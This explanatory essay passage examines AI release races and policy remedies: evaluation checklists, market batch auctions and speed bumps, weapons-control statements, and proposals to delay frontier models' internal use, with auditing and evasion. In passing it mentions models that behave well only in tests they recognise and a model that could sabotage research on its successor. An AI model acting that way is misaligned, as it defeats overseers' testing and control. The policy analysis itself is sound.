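In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen access over time.

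Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also ask for time to fix problems before findings are published. This is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but the public may then learn of a problem only after the model's release. An embedded evaluation therefore protects the current release only if the people inside the company act on it.

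### Deciding whether a short evaluation is enough

Whoever has to approve a release after a shortened evaluation can work through these questions:

1. Which planned steps did the team drop? More computers can replace missing repeats but not a missing expert trial.
2. How many failures a month would be tolerable, and are there enough independent clean runs to support that number?
3. Did people read a random sample of the transcripts, including those that the scorer passed?
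4. Did the testers have the final version? If not, what has changed since their checkpoint, and which tests did the team repeat?
5. Did the tests use the thinking budgets, deadlines, instructions and tools that customers will have?
6. Was there time to fix what the tests found and to test the repaired model on new tasks?
7. If the tests missed something, what will limit the harm?
8. Can the person who judges the results postpone the release?

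Answering the second question often shows that testing isn't enough. A company that expects a million tasks a month and can tolerate ten serious failures among them needs a failure rate of at most 0.001%. Showing that takes 300,000 runs without a serious failure, or 1,000 days on the 100 copies in the example. The company can pay for more copies, or rely on preset limits and delays to make each failure less serious.

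It can also start with a small release. If the first month covers only 10,000 tasks, a failure rate of 0.33% would cause about 33 failures instead of 3,300, and staff can study those before giving more people access. This works for failures that people notice quickly and can fix, but not for one that could be catastrophic the first time it happens.

Some results should stop a release even when the team has completed every planned test. One is that testing keeps turning up new kinds of failure. The chance that the next run will reveal a new kind is roughly

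number of kinds seen exactly once / number of runs

If 900 test runs produced nine kinds of failure that occurred only once each, about one later run in a hundred will fail in a way the tests didn't reveal. That is about 10,000 failures in the first million tasks. Fixing the nine known faults doesn't change this estimate.

The evaluation is also too weak to support a release if its conclusion depends on a disputed scoring rule, or if the developer treats passing a test as proof of safety when the test was too easy to reveal the model's limits. The same is true if a small change makes a failure disappear and nobody can explain why, or if the model behaves well only in tests it recognises.

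The company then has to postpone the release or restrict it to uses the tests support. It may lose customers either way, unless its rivals also face a mandatory waiting period.

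## Rules that make being first pay less

A company that delays a release while its rivals continue may lose its lead for very little extra safety, because in formal models of AI races the rivals slow down only partly, or only if they believe the company is committed to the delay. A rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of being careful.

A mandatory waiting period doesn't necessarily take away the reward for being first. Suppose one company would finish a product on 1 March and its rival on 8 March, and a new law makes each of them wait 30 days before selling. The first company still starts selling a week earlier, so both have as much reason as before to rush the work before the wait. The law protects only the tests that fit within the 30 days, because skipping them wouldn't let either company sell sooner. To make first place worth less, a rule has to count close finishes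 as a tie or give the runner-up more of the prize.

### Ties in the market

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions in 2015 to end the races over stale quotes. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at once at a single price. An order placed early in the interval has no advantage over one placed late, so traders have to compete on price.

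Suppose again that a firm offers 1,000 shares of a fund at $500.00, and a price jump in Chicago makes them worth $500.05. Two other firms send orders to buy, 10 microseconds apart. On an ordinary exchange, the earlier firm gets the shares at $500.00 and gains $50. In a batch auction, the earlier firm might bid $500.03 and the later one $500.04. The later firm then gets the shares at a price between $500.03 and $500.04. The firm that offered the shares loses at most $20 instead of $50, and nothing if its cancellation arrives before the batch closes.

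Speed still matters when the price jumps so late in the batch interval that only the faster firm can get its order in. If one firm is faster by δ and each batch lasts τ, this happens in a fraction δ/τ of jumps. For a lead of 10 microseconds and a batch of a tenth of a second, that is one jump in 10,000, and the profit from so few jumps would hardly cover the cost of a new microwave link.

An exchange can easily enforce the rule on its own trading, since every order passes through its computer. But Aquilina and colleagues' estimate of a 17% smaller spread depends on the races disappearing, and they can continue on any other exchange that trades the same shares without the rule. Since 2015, Cboe Europe has run auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second, but they have remained a small part of European trading. Taiwan's stock exchange used to match orders in batches every few seconds, but it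 switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections, so they have little reason to end the races unless a regulator makes all of them do it.

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. The American exchange IEX delays them by 350 microseconds by sending them through about 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. Every order gets the same delay, so they arrive in the same sequence as before. But the exchange's own computer receives prices from other markets without the delay, so it can adjust standing orders that customers have tied to the market price before a faster trader reaches them. This doesn't protect ordinary offers at a fixed price.

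The Canadian exchange Alpha introduced an unequal delay in 2015. It held most orders for one to three milliseconds but exempted those that could only add new offers, so the firms making offers had time to withdraw outdated ones. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that these firms benefited while trading became more expensive across the market. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Bank of Canada researchers, 2018) found no increase in overall trading costs. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the delay's effect is hard to isolate.

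A trading halt gives all traders time to think at once, as the five-second stop did in the Flash Crash, but a halt that traders can see coming may start a race to sell. In January 2016 China began to stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell by 7%. The index hit both limits on the first day. Three days later it hit both again in less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended the rule. As prices neared a limit, anyone afraid of being locked in had a reason to sell before others did. Shares were also falling for other reasons, so nobody can be sure how much the rule contributed to the fall.

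American limits are further apart. In March 2020 the S&P 500 reached the first limit, a 7% fall, on four days. Each time, trading resumed after 15 minutes and the index did not reach the next limit, at 13%.

### A prize for the runner-up

A scientific journal can reduce the reward for haste by accepting work that comes second. *PLOS Biology*'s editors announced in *The Importance of Being Second* (2018) that they would consider a study submitted up to six months after a rival published the same finding.

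Extra checking lowers a team's expected citations far less when the second team to finish can also publish. Suppose the first team to publish gets 100 citations and the second gets 79, in line with Hill and Stein's estimate that losers get 21% fewer. If two more months of checking lowered a team's chance of being first from 50% to 30%, its expected citations would drop from 89.5 to 85.3, or about 5%. If the team could publish only by being first, its expected citations would drop from 50 to 30, or 40%.

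Publication dates make the journal's rule easy to apply. A team could cheat by copying the winner's result within the six months, though an editor can ask for dated laboratory records. More importantly, one journal can't control how much credit other scientists give to whoever was first. In structural biology, teams that lost a race usually published anyway, yet people still hurried. Protection for second place should therefore help most in fields where journals routinely reject papers that report a result second.

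### Promises about weapons

On 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a statement can weaken racing pressure by reducing fear, because a government has less reason to automate if it believes its rival has not. A government also loses little by giving up automation, since deciding faster than its rival helps very little once missiles are in the air.

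The statement is not a treaty, however, and it provides for no inspections. Russia, which inherited the Soviet Perimeter system, was not a party to it. Inspectors would struggle anyway, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program orders the launch. A country could also keep a person in the process but give that person almost no time to decide.

Governments have made less progress on other weapons. After 13 years of discussion, they agreed at a United Nations conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draw up a text. Governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

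The Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command to start work about a year before the experts' deadline, so the rules may arrive after armed forces have built their systems around speed. Compliance with even a binding text would be hard to verify, since a software update could remove a human approval step overnight. Negotiators would also need an exception for defences such as those on ships, because a crew that had to approve each interception could be too slow to save the ship.

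### Waiting periods for new AI models

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down because AI now contributes so much to building its successors that its capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time, but he believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Because some agreements between competing companies would raise legal problems, he wants democratic governments to support common limits.

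*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns this into an outline for legislation. It proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research on future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both waits in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.) The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the latest AI system they are allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

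These figures suggest why a company acting alone would choose the shorter wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the modelled delays apply roughly to one company, a 60-day wait could erase Anthropic's whole lead, while a 14-day wait would set it back a little over a month. If a law imposed the 60-day wait on every American company, none would fall behind the others because of it.

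Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company used the delay to move people into security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it is some evidence that a developer can make use of extra time.

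Fourteen days, or ten business days, is short for testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days are appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Developers can start some tests during training, so not all of the evaluation has to happen during the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is still close to speechless at how inadequate he finds the offer. He treats it as optimistic to assume that models will take six more generations to reach a dangerous level, and 14-day waits would add up to 84 days over that period.

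Amodei doesn't accept that a company acting alone must lose. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may work well for practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a risk report, but a rival has less reason to copy a month-long delay. Mowshowitz (2026) also objects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set an example, which induces others to race.

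### Which models may build the next ones

Other proposals would restrict the models that a company may use in its own research more tightly.

| Proposal | Models the company may use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Those trained at least 60 to 90 days ago | The previous model is almost as useful |
| Anna Wang | Those registered at least 10 days ago, perhaps rising to 90 | The company may use a model it never registered |
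| AI Futures Project | Those trained at least 9 months ago | Rivals abroad gain more ground |
| Brinton | Those already released to the public | The company has a new reason to release early |

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) describes the procedure in most detail. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact numbers that make up a checkpoint. For the next 10 days, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Lawmakers could extend the wait towards 90 days as models develop problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together. The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

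Wang would let the company keep training a checkpoint during the wait. If training had to stop too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also keep improving their algorithms during the pause, so progress could jump when training resumed.

The nine-month rule, from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, gets stricter as progress speeds up. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve at 1.9 times the earlier rate. At that rate, a nine-month-old model is as far behind as a 17-month-old one used to be. People who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development therefore have less reason to oppose the rule. The rule would also usually let the public use a model before the developer's own researchers do, and it would postpone the point at which a model could sabotage the research that produces its successor.

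*If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, 2026) proposes that developers be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton doesn't expect this to slow the race enough by itself, but a regulator could easily explain the rule, and companies could keep selling their products. The rule would matter most for models that a company wants to use but doesn't dare to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that such models may already exist.

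Under Brinton's rule, however, releasing a model would also unlock it for research, so a company that had fallen behind would have a stronger reason to cut its safety tests short. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying only the release while development and internal use continue. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that people inside a company can misuse an unreleased model and that thieves can steal it.

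Like IEX's speed bump, all four proposals preserve the order of arrival. A regulator could instead imitate the batch auction by allowing releases on only four dates a year. A company that finished a week ahead of its rival would then usually gain nothing. But a company about to miss a date would face a three-month delay, and might cut its tests to avoid it.

### Checking and evasion

A hash proves which checkpoint a developer registered and when, but it can't reveal one the developer didn't register. Auditors therefore also have to see what the company's computers are running. The AI Futures Project wants to give auditors the same access as a privileged employee and to protect whistleblowers.

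Auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research. An engineer who asks a model to speed up some software may be improving a product, the next training run, or both. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make this judgment with practice, but finds it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research.

Another of the group's proposals avoids much of that judgement. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then be paying for work its competitors could use. Of the AI proposals, this one most reduces the reward for being first, though only for the published work. Companies could try to get round the limits by paying an outside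 firm to generate training data for them, so the group would ban such purchases.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei is open to limits on computing but prefers to block training and release until a company has suitable safeguards. The company that finishes its safeguards first can then train and release first, which gives it a reason to speed up its work on safeguards. The AI Futures Project prefers a system with a similar aim, in which independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe and the company would have to keep that risk below a limit.

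The group's example limit is about 1% a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the combined chance of catastrophe reaches 40% in 17 months. The group calls the figure enormously high. It comes from an illustration in which the assessors put the risk of a full-speed race at 75%, and the group describes the illustration's numbers as highly uncertain. The system also depends on the assessors' estimates. Companies would press the assessors to lower them, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

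Liability makes mistakes more expensive for the company that makes them. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by carelessness, even when they have obeyed every safety rule. This would discourage haste when a company can afford to pay for the damage. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability provides much less protection against a catastrophe.

### Rivals in other countries

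An American law can't bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Chinese developers learn a lot from the outputs of American models and from American algorithms, so their progress would slow too. American companies that used the time to protect their models from theft might even extend their lead.

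A year may not be enough to make the risk very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that this would take many years, and therefore probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing.

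Enforcing such an agreement would require detecting hidden computing centres, which is harder than placing auditors in a few American companies. The agreement could also leave a lot of computing power unused, and if it then collapsed, AI could advance very quickly.

### When speed protects people

Delay can do harm in computer security, where defenders are often racing attackers. Suppose a new model finds a flaw in widely used software. Attackers need five days to turn the flaw into a working attack, and defenders need 20 days to write a fix and get people to install it. If both sides get the model on the same day, users are exposed for 15 days. If both sides have to wait another month, users are still exposed for 15 days when the wait ends. If defenders get the model a month before attackers, users are never exposed.

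Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted first release of Claude Mythos Preview, followed this reasoning. In *Should we pace AI self improvement*, Fist and Khan cite it and the US government's 30-day early access as ways to repair software before attackers have the same abilities. They doubt this approach would work as well in biology, where nobody can install a patch against a new virus.

A rule that stops every change also stops repairs. QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), a summary of a talk by two Netflix employees, warns that a blanket freeze delays security patches and creates a backlog of changes that then go live all at once. Wang's proposal therefore has an emergency exception, under which an auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint to respond to one incident. The body that sets the rules would later confirm or revoke the decision.

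Delay does little harm where no race exists. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company that waits seven days before installing new software packages, because attackers sometimes hijack a popular package. In the first twelve days, the system refused 71 downloads, and the ones Jurković examined were ordinary updates. The company could adopt this rule without waiting for others to do the same, because it rarely gains anything by installing an update a few days sooner. But the rule protects the company only if somebody else finds the hijacked package during the wait, and it needs an exception for updates that repair a flaw attackers are already using.

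### The case against slowing

The main moral argument against a long delay is that people die while they wait. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the choice to heart surgery. A patient may die during surgery, but without it the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up. Amodei feels this urgency too, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

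The argument depends heavily on how much the delay reduces risk. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, which is the assumption most favorable to the argument. Waiting a year would still save lives among people alive today if it reduced the chance of superintelligence killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Lowering the risk from 10% to 8% would easily justify the wait, but lowering it from 1% to 0.9% would not.

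Amodei himself considers a complete pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Fist and Khan worry that crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres, would hold back medicine and other useful work as well as dangerous research. They would instead set thresholds for the riskiest automated research and move people and computing from that research into applying AI and strengthening defences.

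The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Elon Musk would never slow down, let alone China. This is a good reason to distrust a voluntary agreement, which one refusal can undo. It is a weaker objection to an American law, because Musk's company would have to obey it. The objection is much stronger against an agreement between countries, because no court could enforce it in the same way.
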